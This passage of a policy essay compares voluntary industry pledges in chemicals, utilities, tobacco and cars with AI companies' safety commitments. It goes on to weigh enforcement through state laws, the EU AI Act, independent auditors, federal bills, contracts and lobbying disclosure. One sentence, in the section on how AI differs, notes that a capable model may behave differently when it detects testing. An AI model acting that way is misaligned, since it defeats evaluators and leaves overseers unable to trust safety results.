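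The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members who broke the rules, and the others did not. Lenox and Nash suspect this explains the difference, but they call it speculation because the programmes also differed in other ways. For example, Nash writes that the textile makers' association left its environmental code optional. About a third of members adopted it, often because they supplied clothing brands with their own codes, such as Levi's and Gap. A clean firm might join such a programme to please a customer, whether or not the association ever expelled anyone.

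Customers and suppliers can also enforce a code when an association will not. Nash describes a 1995 study of 16 medium-sized companies in Responsible Care. Some said the programme had changed little beyond their paperwork, while others said it had transformed how they thought about safety. But all 16 had begun auditing the firms that transported their chemicals, and a handful had stopped using distributors that fell short. The study is small and relies on what the companies told interviewers. Still, a company can replace a supplier, so it has less reason to be lenient than an association that needs its members' dues.

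When a company joins may also matter. In the mid-1990s American electric utilities and the Department of Energy set up the Climate Challenge, a voluntary programme to reduce greenhouse gases. The Clinton administration was considering limits on emissions, and the utilities wanted to show that limits were unnecessary. Each utility chose its own commitment and reported its progress every year. The department imposed no penalties, and a utility could leave at any time. By 2000 the programme had 124 agreements with utilities that produced about 60% of the industry's carbon emissions.

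Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 utilities, including some that never joined the voluntary agreement. Early joiners, which enrolled at the official launch in March 1995, cut their emissions significantly more than utilities that stayed out. Late joiners, which signed afterwards, did not, and participants as a whole did not differ significantly from non-participants.

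Utilities that joined early faced more political pressure in their states, depended more on regulators, were better known and had closer ties to the trade association. Late joiners faced less of this pressure, but signing could help them answer criticism for not having joined, even if they then did little. Nine months after the launch, for example, a non-profit group named Virginia Power one of the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined.

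Joining early may not have caused the cuts. The early joiners had already invested more in reducing emissions and hoped that officials would credit their recorded cuts if a law later required reductions, so they might have continued without the programme. Wang and colleagues similarly found that the first group of AI companies to make the 2023 White House commitments scored higher than the second. In both cases, the companies that helped design the pledge may have based it on what they were already doing.

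In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, including some that had committed to finding and correcting their own violations. These plants were more likely to keep that commitment if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law.

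So a threat can lead companies to make promises they don't keep, as the threat of a law did with Do Not Track. Regular inspection seems to work better, but regulators don't choose at random which plants to monitor. These plants were also promising to obey existing law, while most AI pledges go beyond it.

### Do pledges weaken the case for law?

The earlier worked example assumed that a pledge would cut a law's chance of passing from 60% to 20%. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) used experiments to test whether pledges reduce support for laws among voters, environmental activists and government officials. Modest voluntary programmes reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups, especially if every company in the industry took part.

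In one version of the test in Malhotra (2019), researchers first asked people how much they supported a strict rule, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then described a voluntary plan in which companies might use either 70% or 30% recycled plastic in their containers, with either all or half of the industry taking part. Finally, they asked again about the ban.

They used the answers to simulate political contests between supporters and opponents of regulation. Supporters won 68% of the simulations when there was no voluntary programme, 16% when the whole industry made a weak promise, and 4% when it made a demanding one. The weak promise therefore had about four-fifths of the effect of the demanding one.

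The White House Accord resembles that weak but widely shared promise in some ways. Most leading American developers signed it, and it does not commit them to withhold a model. But people in the experiments read the researchers' descriptions of programmes, and the simulations do not estimate whether a real legislature would pass a law.

Later experiments found much smaller effects. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) reports two experiments on more than 2,800 people chosen to resemble the American population. ("ESG" refers to companies' environmental, social and governance policies.) The researchers published their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

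In the first experiment, some people read about Coca-Cola's promises to reduce plastic waste and others did not. Some also learned that the company supported or opposed a bill requiring refundable deposits on bottles. The promises made no significant difference to people's support for the bill. They improved people's opinion of Coca-Cola's morality and credibility, but did not make the company better at persuading people to support or oppose the bill.

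The second experiment concerned insecticides that harm bees, a subject on which Malhotra and colleagues had found some of their largest effects. People who read about Walmart's efforts to reduce their use became slightly more supportive of regulation, by about three points out of 100. They were more likely to think the problem was already being solved, a belief associated with lower support for a law. But they also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose a law, a belief associated with higher support. The two effects largely offset each other.

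Those tests involved one company's efforts, but the earlier study had found the strongest effect when a whole industry acted, so Kim and colleagues also repeated the whole-industry test. They found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a comprehension check, support fell by less than two points.

If these results are right, the worked example greatly overstates how much a pledge can achieve through public opinion. A change of two or three points in public support is unlikely to repay what the firm spent on its pledge, so lobbying would be a much better investment.

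The second study tested only members of the public, so it does not settle the matter. Officials and activists decide whether a bill gets written and whether anyone campaigns for it, and the only evidence here that pledges influence them comes from Malhotra and colleagues. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments provide little evidence about whether voluntary efforts help a firm when it lobbies regulators directly. House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the companies' principles on the day of the White House Accord, which shows how a pledge can be useful to a politician without changing any voter's mind.

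There is also some evidence that pledges make it easier to pass laws. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) found that when a company announces a change, such as a switch to cage-free eggs, support for a law requiring that change can increase, though the effect depended on people's politics. Some people may not see an issue as a matter for the law until a well-known company acts on it. A voluntary practice also shows legislators that a rule is feasible. California's SB 53 required large developers to publish safety frameworks after most of the leading ones had started doing so.

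A pledge could delay a law and still shape its content. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical paper, finds that allowing firms to regulate themselves saves administrative costs but leads to delays. Another danger for AI is that legislators will copy only the parts of a pledge that companies found easy.

### Lobbying against the promise itself

The subject of a company's lobbying may be a better guide to whether its pledge will hold than the fact that it lobbies. The British food companies that cut salt fought mainly over labels, which their salt targets did not cover. In three industries whose pledges failed, companies lobbied against binding rules on the same subject as their pledge. Cigarette companies promised to restrain their advertising, then obtained a law that stopped the FTC from regulating it. European carmakers promised to reduce CO2 emissions and lobbied to weaken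 a binding limit on them. Online advertisers said they would act on Do Not Track signals, and their representative testified against a bill on the same subject.

The Climate Challenge fits this pattern too. In 1996 Tom Kuhn, the president of the utilities' trade association, said utilities would continue their voluntary programmes "while opposing government and international mandates". The programme as a whole made no measurable difference, but some of its early members cut their emissions. An association's lobbying is therefore not enough to predict what each member will do.

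DuPont eventually kept its 1975 promise to stop making CFCs, after resisting limits on them for about eleven years. It began supporting limits in 1986, two years before it announced that it would stop. This change in its lobbying was an early sign that the promise had become more credible.

Opposing enforcement of a pledge may be more a result of failing to keep it than a cause. The carmakers were already far behind their target when the Commission proposed its limit in 2007, and a company that expects to miss a target has good reason to fight a law that would fine it. Advertisers had also missed their Do Not Track deadline before the testimony. Only the cigarette companies' lobbying was a clear warning before their pledge began to fail.

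In at least one case, companies also opposed a binding rule but still did what they had pledged. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans much like the frameworks they had promised in Seoul a few months earlier. All three have published frameworks. But SB 1047 would also have let the state sue developers over catastrophes, so a company could have opposed the liability while still intending to publish a plan.

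A company's opposition to a bill is stronger evidence against its promise when the bill adds little to that promise except enforcement. Outside audits will be a good test because the six signers of the White House Accord have promised to hire auditors. If one of them then fought a simple legal requirement to do so, outsiders would have a strong reason to doubt its promise. Anthropic has already supported an audit bill in Illinois.

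### Cheap and costly AI promises

AI companies have made several promises that differ greatly in cost. The table rates them on the same factors as the earlier pledges.

| Factor | Testing models and publishing reports | Hiring an outside auditor | Delaying a release or pausing training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low | Low to moderate | High |
| Precision | Fair, though often without deadlines | Exact date for hiring, open on the audit's scope | Poor, with unclear thresholds or exceptions |
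| Outside verification | Anyone can see whether a report exists | An auditor that the company chooses | Limited access for a few evaluators |
| Who judges compliance | The public and some regulators | The company's board | The company |
| Sanction | Fines under state law for the largest developers | None stated | None stated |
| Threat of law | Partly law already | Moderate; California dropped an audit rule in 2025 | Uncertain; a Senate draft would let officials block unsafe models |
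| Firms and shared reputation | 20 in the Seoul commitments; partly shared | Six in the White House Accord; partly shared | Each company sets its own terms |
| Lobbying | Several opposed SB 1047, then accepted SB 53 | Anthropic backed an Illinois audit bill | A group Meta co-founded fought New York's ban on very risky releases |
| Record so far | All six White House Accord signers have frameworks | First deadline is 31 December 2026 | Short pauses by OpenAI; Anthropic withdrew its promise |
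| Credibility | High | Moderate | Low |

Companies will probably keep testing their models and publishing the results, because they need many of the tests for commercial reasons and the largest developers now have legal duties to publish. But the reports may be incomplete, late or wrong, and a company can publish a framework on time without making its models safer.

The six companies will probably hire auditors too, because breaking that promise would be obvious within weeks. They are less likely to give all the auditors the access they need. In Responsible Care, the closest precedent, outside auditors checked whether companies had management systems, and researchers found no clear improvement in emissions or accidents.

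Protecting model weights falls between the promises that are easy to keep and those that are hard to keep. Security is expensive and slows researchers, but a company also wants to stop rivals from stealing its product. Companies scored worst on this commitment in the study by Wang and colleagues. A company already has strong reasons to guard against ordinary thieves, so the pledge matters most for expensive defences against foreign intelligence services and the company's own senior staff.

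The promise to delay a dangerous model deserves much less confidence. The companies usually decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold, and OpenAI and Google have said that their safeguards may depend on what competitors do. A company with such a clause can relax its safeguards under it without technically breaking its framework. A company's record of keeping its promises can therefore be misleading, because pledges that require less are easier to keep.

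Promises to pause training are the least credible. Anthropic withdrew the clearest one, and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted only days or weeks. The earlier industries offer no clear example of a company giving up its main business for a long period because of a voluntary pledge. DuPont comes closest, but it had substitutes to sell.

A low rating means only that outsiders should not rely on a pause when they decide whether a law is necessary. The company's managers may fully intend to pause and still change their minds when pausing would hurt investors, employees and customers. They might also keep the promise if a model caused a frightening accident.

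### Where AI differs from the earlier industries

AI has few leading developers, which should make mutual supervision easier, as it did for the nuclear utilities. But the utilities had local monopolies, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers and researchers. Each therefore loses more than a utility did by slowing down or sharing what it knows.

AI companies' reputations are also less closely tied together than those of chemical companies or nuclear plants. Lenox distinguishes outsiders' ability to tell competitors apart from their ability to judge how well each one performs. When outsiders can do only the first, he calls their response "simplistic but targeted". This describes AI fairly well, since many people can tell Anthropic from Meta but few can judge whether either company's models are safe. A company can therefore gain from looking careful even if its safeguards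 are no better than a competitor's.

Openness can also bring a company more criticism. Lenox warns that activists may target firms that release information, because it gives them something to examine. This happened to the British food companies that signed the salt pledge, and METR harshly criticized Anthropic after Anthropic gave it access to unpublished material. A company that revealed nothing would have avoided such criticism. If outsiders judge companies only by the faults they can find, they will discourage the disclosure they need.

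Researchers also lack an agreed measure of harm from AI. In earlier industries, they could measure a car's CO2 emissions or a plant's toxic releases, even if companies sometimes manipulated the numbers. AI companies are trying to prevent disasters that have not happened, and experts disagree about what a worrying test result means. The companies are in a similar position to DuPont in 1975, which could always ask for more evidence. AI testing has the further problem that a capable model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

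AI technology also changes much faster. European carmakers had ten years to meet their target, while AI companies have rewritten important parts of their frameworks within two or three. Some revision is necessary, because a test designed for one model may be useless for a later one. King lists sanctions, impartial checks and a way to negotiate new rules among the features of effective programmes. But in the forum he describes, members discuss and agree on changes, while an AI company usually revises its framework alone. Outsiders then have to work out whether a change reflects better science or a wish to escape an awkward promise.

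International rivalry makes demanding promises harder to keep. American companies argue that if they stop, Chinese developers will continue. The Montreal Protocol eased a similar worry among CFC producers, but AI has no such treaty. However, rivalry is a much stronger reason to refuse to pause training than to refuse to test models or publish results. A developer gives up little of its technical lead by revealing that it tested a model for dangerous abilities.

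Several AI companies also ask for regulation, as DuPont and other American chemical makers eventually did. DuPont's request was useful evidence of whether it would keep its promise, because it concerned the same product it had promised to stop making. The AI laws that companies have welcomed so far mainly cover publishing and reporting, so supporting them is little evidence of whether the companies would keep their more demanding promises.

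## Ways to make AI safety commitments enforceable

If one of the six signers of the White House Accord hired a friendly auditor and showed it very little, nobody would have a clear right to complain. Several kinds of law and contract could give someone that right. Existing laws against misleading customers and investors are the quickest to use.

### Suing over what companies have said

The FTC can act against deceptive statements by AI companies, as it did against Google and Facebook. In mid-October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena demands evidence and does not accuse the recipient of wrongdoing. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

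To win a case over a safety pledge, the FTC would have to show that the pledge misled customers about something that mattered to them. That could be difficult with a promise to pause training, since few people who pay for a chatbot have read its developer's safety framework. The FTC would have a stronger case if the customer were a bank or hospital that had compared developers' safeguards before choosing one. Even if it won, the FTC usually gets only an order for a first violation.

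State attorneys general enforce similar laws, and many can seek fines for a first offence. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals an AI tool for summarising patients' records, and in 2024 it settled with the Texas attorney general over its claims about how rarely the tool made serious errors. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain how it measured accuracy. In January 2026 Kentucky's attorney general sued the maker of the Character.AI companion chatbots under the state's consumer protection law. Neither case concerned a pledge about catastrophic risk.

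In November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and on company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Private plaintiffs under that law must show that they lost money or property, so the suit may fail before a judge considers the warnings. If it survives, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents, as plaintiffs did in the lawsuits that revealed what tobacco companies knew.

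Investors may soon have a stronger claim than customers. OpenAI and Anthropic are moving towards stock market listings, and people who buy shares in a new listing can sue over a materially false statement in the offering documents without proving intent to deceive. Regulators have already used securities law against false assurances about safety. In 2019 a dam collapsed at a Vale mine in Brazil, killing 270 people. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Vale of misleading investors about the safety of its dams, and in 2023 the company agreed to pay $55.9 million.

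Laws against deception punish companies for false statements rather than dangerous decisions. They pose little risk to a company that openly drops a promise or warns investors that it may do so at any time.

### Laws that hold a company to its own framework

California, New York and the European Union now regulate the safety of the most powerful models directly. The table uses the number of calculations in a model's training as a rough measure of its size and cost.

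| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same companies | Makers of general-purpose models, with the strictest duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Test the most powerful models, assess and reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents |
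| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general, alongside a new oversight office | European Commission |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

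SB 53 turns part of a voluntary pledge into a binding rule. Large developers write their own frameworks, but the law requires them to follow what they publish. It also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers.

A dispute in February 2026 showed how much compliance can depend on the framework's wording. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that the company rated as high-risk for cybersecurity, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied. It interpreted an ambiguous sentence it had written in the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model could also act on its own for long periods. The Midas Project could not sue, because only the attorney general can enforce the law.

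Under California's SB 53, an AI company can rewrite its own safety commitments. The law lists the subjects that a developer's safety framework must cover but sets no minimum level of safety. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, which SB 53 did not require it to keep.

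Companies have much less room to weaken their commitments in Europe. The AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a company can't remove that duty by editing its own safety framework. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. The voluntary code that accompanies the Act also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI accepted that part of the code in 2025, a year before they made much the same promise to Trump.

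The maximum fines also differ greatly. Google's parent company took in about $400 billion in 2025, so the Commission could in theory fine it about $12 billion. California's maximum fine for one violation equals little more than a minute of that revenue. But the Commission has had the power to fine these developers for only four months, and a large fine on an American company would be politically difficult.

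California could close most of the gap without writing detailed technical rules. It could set a minimum standard for frameworks and require notice before a company weakens one. The old version could continue to apply to models already in training, which would stop a company from changing its threshold just as a model reached it. These requirements would also somewhat delay changes that a company had good scientific reasons to make.

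### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor can check whether a company followed its own framework or, which is harder, whether the framework is good enough. Auditors in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, mostly did the first, and a company could pass while its pollution stayed the same.

In either case the auditor's independence matters, and the best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment in which a randomly chosen group of plants had auditors assigned to them at random instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, other inspectors repeated some of their measurements, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more.

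When plants chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. Auditors who were assigned to plants in the experiment were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. Smoke is also far easier to measure than an AI model's willingness to deceive its developer. But if auditors misreport a number that another inspector can check, they will find it easier to misreport something that is a matter of judgement.

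Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House Accord does not define who may carry out an assessment or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor might have helped design the controls it is checking, or might agree to a scope that excludes the main risks. These gaps are real, although Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter qualifications.

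Financial auditing has faced the same problem for decades. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress barred accountants from selling many consulting services to companies they audit and created a board to inspect the auditors, but companies still pay their own auditors. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that AI oversight will begin too late without truly independent checks and records that companies make at the time of their decisions. Without those records, an auditor who arrives months after a release has to rely on what managers remember.

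Evaluators' need for access to models also puts pressure on them, even when they are unpaid. Few organisations can test a frontier model well, and those that can need developers' permission. An evaluator that wants to test next year's model has a reason to soften its criticism of this year's.

### The bills in Congress

Several federal proposals would give somebody power to correct what an auditor or tester finds. None had become law by early December 2026.

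| Proposal | Who would examine the models | What the government could do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised in November | Licensed private verifiers | Block dangerous models | Democrats' version; its original Republican co-leader has not joined |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside the companies | Set safety standards, block a release and limit the pace of development | Bipartisan discussion draft |
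| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Refuse approval for a release | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff |
| Warner's bill | A government board, with access 45 days before release | Set enforceable standards | Blocked on 29 September |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Still in dispute in September | Block a release, subject to a court challenge | Under negotiation in September, with no published text |

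*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the first three. None of them would override stronger state laws, but the Senate draft under negotiation in September would have.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, set out in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), shows how an audit law might work. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would have to publish a framework, follow it and undergo a yearly audit. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards were adequate. A wealthy laboratory with no product to sell could escape the audit because it had no revenue.

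The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend a model's development or use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a fresh finding. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day for breaking the audit rules and $10 million for defying an emergency order. State attorneys general could help enforce the audit rules. Discussing an earlier draft, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argued that their role would keep the federal government from becoming "a single point of failure".

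The developer would still choose its verifier from among the licensed firms. To reduce the resulting conflict of interest, the bill would require the government to supervise those firms and GAO to report every year on their independence. Trahan's office also argued that private organisations could adapt faster than a federal regulator, which is plausible because technical staff are expensive and government hiring is slow. But even with these safeguards, a developer might pick the least demanding verifier.

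The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the July bill left developers to judge, before release, whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The bill would also have permanently stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier models. The November revision drops the override of stronger state laws but still sets no binding federal safety standards.

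The SAFE AI Act goes much further. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and then a discussion draft. According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally or released them. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. In her office's statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs said that Americans' safety should never depend "on a company's promise".

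The draft would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre limit how quickly a developer's models gain new abilities. Of the proposals here, this is the closest to a binding promise to pause. Anthropic withdrew its promise because competitors would carry on without it, and this rule would restrain them too. A company's position on this provision should therefore be better evidence of its willingness to stop than its support for publishing frameworks was.

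Government evaluators have weaknesses too, because they answer to an administration that may want a model released or want to punish a company it dislikes. The draft would also be slow to take effect. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately.

Other legislators want some form of government testing. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published principles for such testing in October, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory tests run by the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

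Congress has little time left to pass any of these. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that as of mid-September, no AI bill approved in committee over the summer had reached the House floor. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the July bill as pending in committee. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

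Even a law passed quickly would need good tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) reviewed a federal blueprint from OpenAI and warned that the blueprint's outside audits and severe-risk evaluations relied on methods that did not yet exist. This is a serious objection to declaring a model safe based on an audit, but a weaker one to checking whether a company ran the tests it promised and told its board the results.

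### Contracts, government purchasing and insurance

A company can bind itself by contract before Congress acts, as clothing brands did in Bangladesh, but it is hard to find another party with a reason to enforce the promise. AI has no obvious equivalent of the garment unions, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California play a similar role for OpenAI. Because OpenAI began as a charity, it needed them not to oppose its restructuring in 2025. In the settlement, OpenAI agreed that a safety committee of its non-profit parent would keep the power to halt a model's release. The two officials can monitor that commitment, but neither has similar power over Google or Meta.

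Large customers could ask for less ambitious terms. A bank might require its supplier to share audit reports and tell it about serious incidents, and reserve the right to cancel and recover its costs. Such terms mostly protect the customer, because a bank has no particular reason to sue over a risk that falls on everyone else.

Governments buy a great deal of AI and could use their contracts to make safety promises enforceable. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that bills the US government while knowingly hiding its failure to meet an important contract term may owe three times the government's loss. An employee who exposes the fraud can receive a share of the money recovered. In 2022 the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a whistleblower's claim that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity terms. The same law could apply to a promise about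 AI audits if agencies wrote it into their contracts.

But the buyer decides which safety terms it wants. In early 2026, the Defense Department pressed Anthropic to drop contract limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When the company refused, the department labelled it a supply chain risk. Purchasing rules written into law would be harder for one administration to reverse.

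Insurance can make carelessness costly, as it does for nuclear utilities. A market for AI insurance is beginning to form. Desai describes a scheme by an accountants' association and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. The scheme combines an ordinary audit of controls with quarterly technical tests. Some insurers, however, have tried to exclude AI from general business policies.

Insurers are good at pricing frequent losses, but they have no claims history for an AI catastrophe, and a large enough one would bankrupt them. A developer also has little reason to buy cover for harm it would not have to pay for. US federal law makes nuclear operators share the cost of a major accident. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a financial interest in its rivals' safety, but it would also require a law.

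### A law that waits for a missed pledge

Legislators who are unwilling to regulate immediately could pass a law that takes effect only if a company breaks its pledge. The European carmakers' deal had no such law behind it, so officials had to propose and negotiate one after the industry had fallen behind.

The earlier invented example shows why this could work. Keeping the pledge costs the firm 20, and complying with the law would cost 100. If breaking the pledge is meant to trigger the law, the firm can expect to save money by keeping the pledge as long as it thinks the law has more than a 20% chance of actually taking effect.

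Germany tried something close to this with drinks packaging. A 1991 regulation spared producers a compulsory deposit on throwaway containers as long as refillable ones kept at least 72% of the market. The refillable share fell below that level in 1997, but the deposit did not take effect until January 2003, after more surveys and several court challenges. Because the target applied to the whole market, a brewer that kept using refillable bottles faced the same deposit on its cans as one that had abandoned refillables.

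An AI version should therefore judge each company separately and use a trigger that is hard to dispute. For example, a law could require government-assigned auditors for any signer of the White House Accord that had not published an independent audit by a set date. An official whom neither the companies nor the White House controls, such as the head of GAO, could certify that a company had missed the deadline. Companies would still lobby to repeal the law or move the date, but they would need votes to do it, as the carmakers did.

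### Comparing lobbying with promises

The public would not learn from any of these methods whether a company was working against its own pledge. Thomas Lyon, who helped develop the economic model of forestalling, wrote *CSR Needs CPR* (2018) with King, Lenox, Toffel and others. They argued that a company's social responsibility should include political responsibility, and that outsiders can't judge a firm's environmental record without knowing what it lobbies for.

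Investors have tried this approach with climate policy. In 2019 Shell compared its own position with those of 19 trade associations. It left one, an American refiners' group, and stayed in nine others with which it partly disagreed. In 2020, 53% of votes cast by Chevron's shareholders supported asking the company to report on whether its lobbying fitted the Paris climate agreement. InfluenceMap, a research group, scores companies using public records, so readers can compare its assessment with a company's own.

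A company that writes its own report can describe a trade association's opposition to a law as a difference of emphasis. Investors also have less power over AI companies. Mark Zuckerberg can outvote Meta's other shareholders, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not yet listed their shares.

A short law could require companies to disclose on federal lobbying forms which side they took on each bill, as Colorado and Massachusetts already do. A fuller report would list each safety pledge beside the company's position on any bill that would enforce it, along with the company's payments to trade associations and super PACs. On audits, the report would reflect well on OpenAI, which endorsed the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The report should also mention that this version of the bill would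 have overridden state audit laws. A company whose lobbying contradicted its pledges would usually face only embarrassment, but it would be fined for omitting information.

The US Constitution protects the right to petition the government, so Congress could hardly forbid a company to lobby against its own promise. But courts have long allowed disclosure rules for lobbyists.

### Rewriting the auditor clause

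The White House Accord's promise on auditors is a single clause. A company should "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls work as intended, in the text quoted by the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The companies later added a date for hiring the auditor, but Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that missing it carries no penalty. An enforceable version might read:

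1. The company will accept an auditor drawn at random from a list of qualified firms kept by the Commerce Department. The auditor must not have advised the company in the past three years. A fund to which all the signers contribute will pay a fixed fee.
2. The auditor will examine every frontier model the company trains, including those that only its staff use. It will report whether the company followed its published framework and whether its controls meet a published minimum standard.
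3. Within five working days of a request, the company will provide unredacted records, access to unreleased models and staff for private interviews. The auditor will list any refusal in its report.
4. The auditor will deliver its first report by 30 June 2027 and another every year.
5. The auditor will publish each report within 30 days of delivery. It may leave out trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but must show the full text to the Commerce Department.
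6. The department or any state attorney general may bring a complaint to three arbitrators, whose decision a court can enforce.
7. A company that obstructs the audit will pay $1 million a day. After 90 days it may not release a new frontier model until it cooperates.

The second term matters because the original clause lets a company set its own standard. The fifth responds to habitual secrecy in the federal government as well as in the companies. In September, a coalition asked the president to publish the government's separate voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

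The daily payments would total $90 million before the ban on new releases began. A company worth close to $1 trillion could afford that, so the ban is the more serious sanction. Companies would also resist the ban most, because a hostile official could misuse it. Leaving the decision to arbitrators reduces that danger but does not remove it.

The companies could sign these terms as a contract now, but a law would be safer. American courts often refuse to enforce a contractual penalty much larger than a reasonable estimate of the harm, and the harm from a late audit is hard to estimate. A contract would also bind only the companies that signed it. Under either a contract or a law, random assignment might give a company a mediocre auditor while good ones are scarce. The department could start with a short list of auditors and lengthen it as more firms qualified.

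### Objections to binding promises

AI changes quickly, so a detailed rule may soon be useless or harmful. Size thresholds are already a worry because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. The July FRONTIER Act let officials raise its thresholds but, according to the summary, not lower them, so an equally dangerous model that used less computation might fall outside the law. Legislators can reduce this problem by setting the duties in law and letting a regulator update the tests, but that requires trusting the regulator.

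Large companies may shape the rules to suit themselves. They have the most lawyers, and their former employees are among the few people qualified to be inspectors. High thresholds for coverage protect small competitors from the cost of compliance. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* quotes a supporter who makes this case for tying coverage to large investments in AI. But thresholds do not stop the biggest firms from persuading officials to adopt their existing practices as the standard. Publishing reports and having several enforcers would make that harder. It would also be harder if companies accepted a standard from outside the industry that they found uncomfortable. The coalition behind a September letter published by ARI (2026) wanted this when it asked the Senate to let government, not companies, set the rules.

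How much a safety rule would help foreign competitors depends on what it requires. Suppose a thorough audit cost $20 million a year, an invented but generous figure. A developer spending $10 billion on AI over three years would pay $60 million for audits, or 0.6% of its spending. That would not decide a race with China, but a long pause might, and a country that paused alone would be taking a real risk. A law can at least cover foreign developers that sell within the country, as the EU's does, though it will be hard to enforce against people who download a model's weights from abroad.

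The most difficult objection is that companies will promise less if their promises bind them, for example by setting modest targets to avoid being fined for missing ambitious ones. When California required websites to disclose how they handled Do Not Track signals, many wrote that they ignored them. Anthropic weakened its framework soon after SB 53 made frameworks enforceable, although it gave other reasons and there is no evidence that the law caused the change.

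A legal minimum for all companies removes much of the reward for promising little, because a company can't lower its obligations below that minimum by promising less. The law could be more lenient about voluntary commitments beyond the minimum. A developer that wanted to abandon one could give 90 days' public notice and explain its reasons to the regulator, and would be fined only if it failed to do so. Some companies would still cut their promises down to what they were sure of keeping. Customers, investors and legislators would then have a more accurate idea of what those companies were willing to do without a law.
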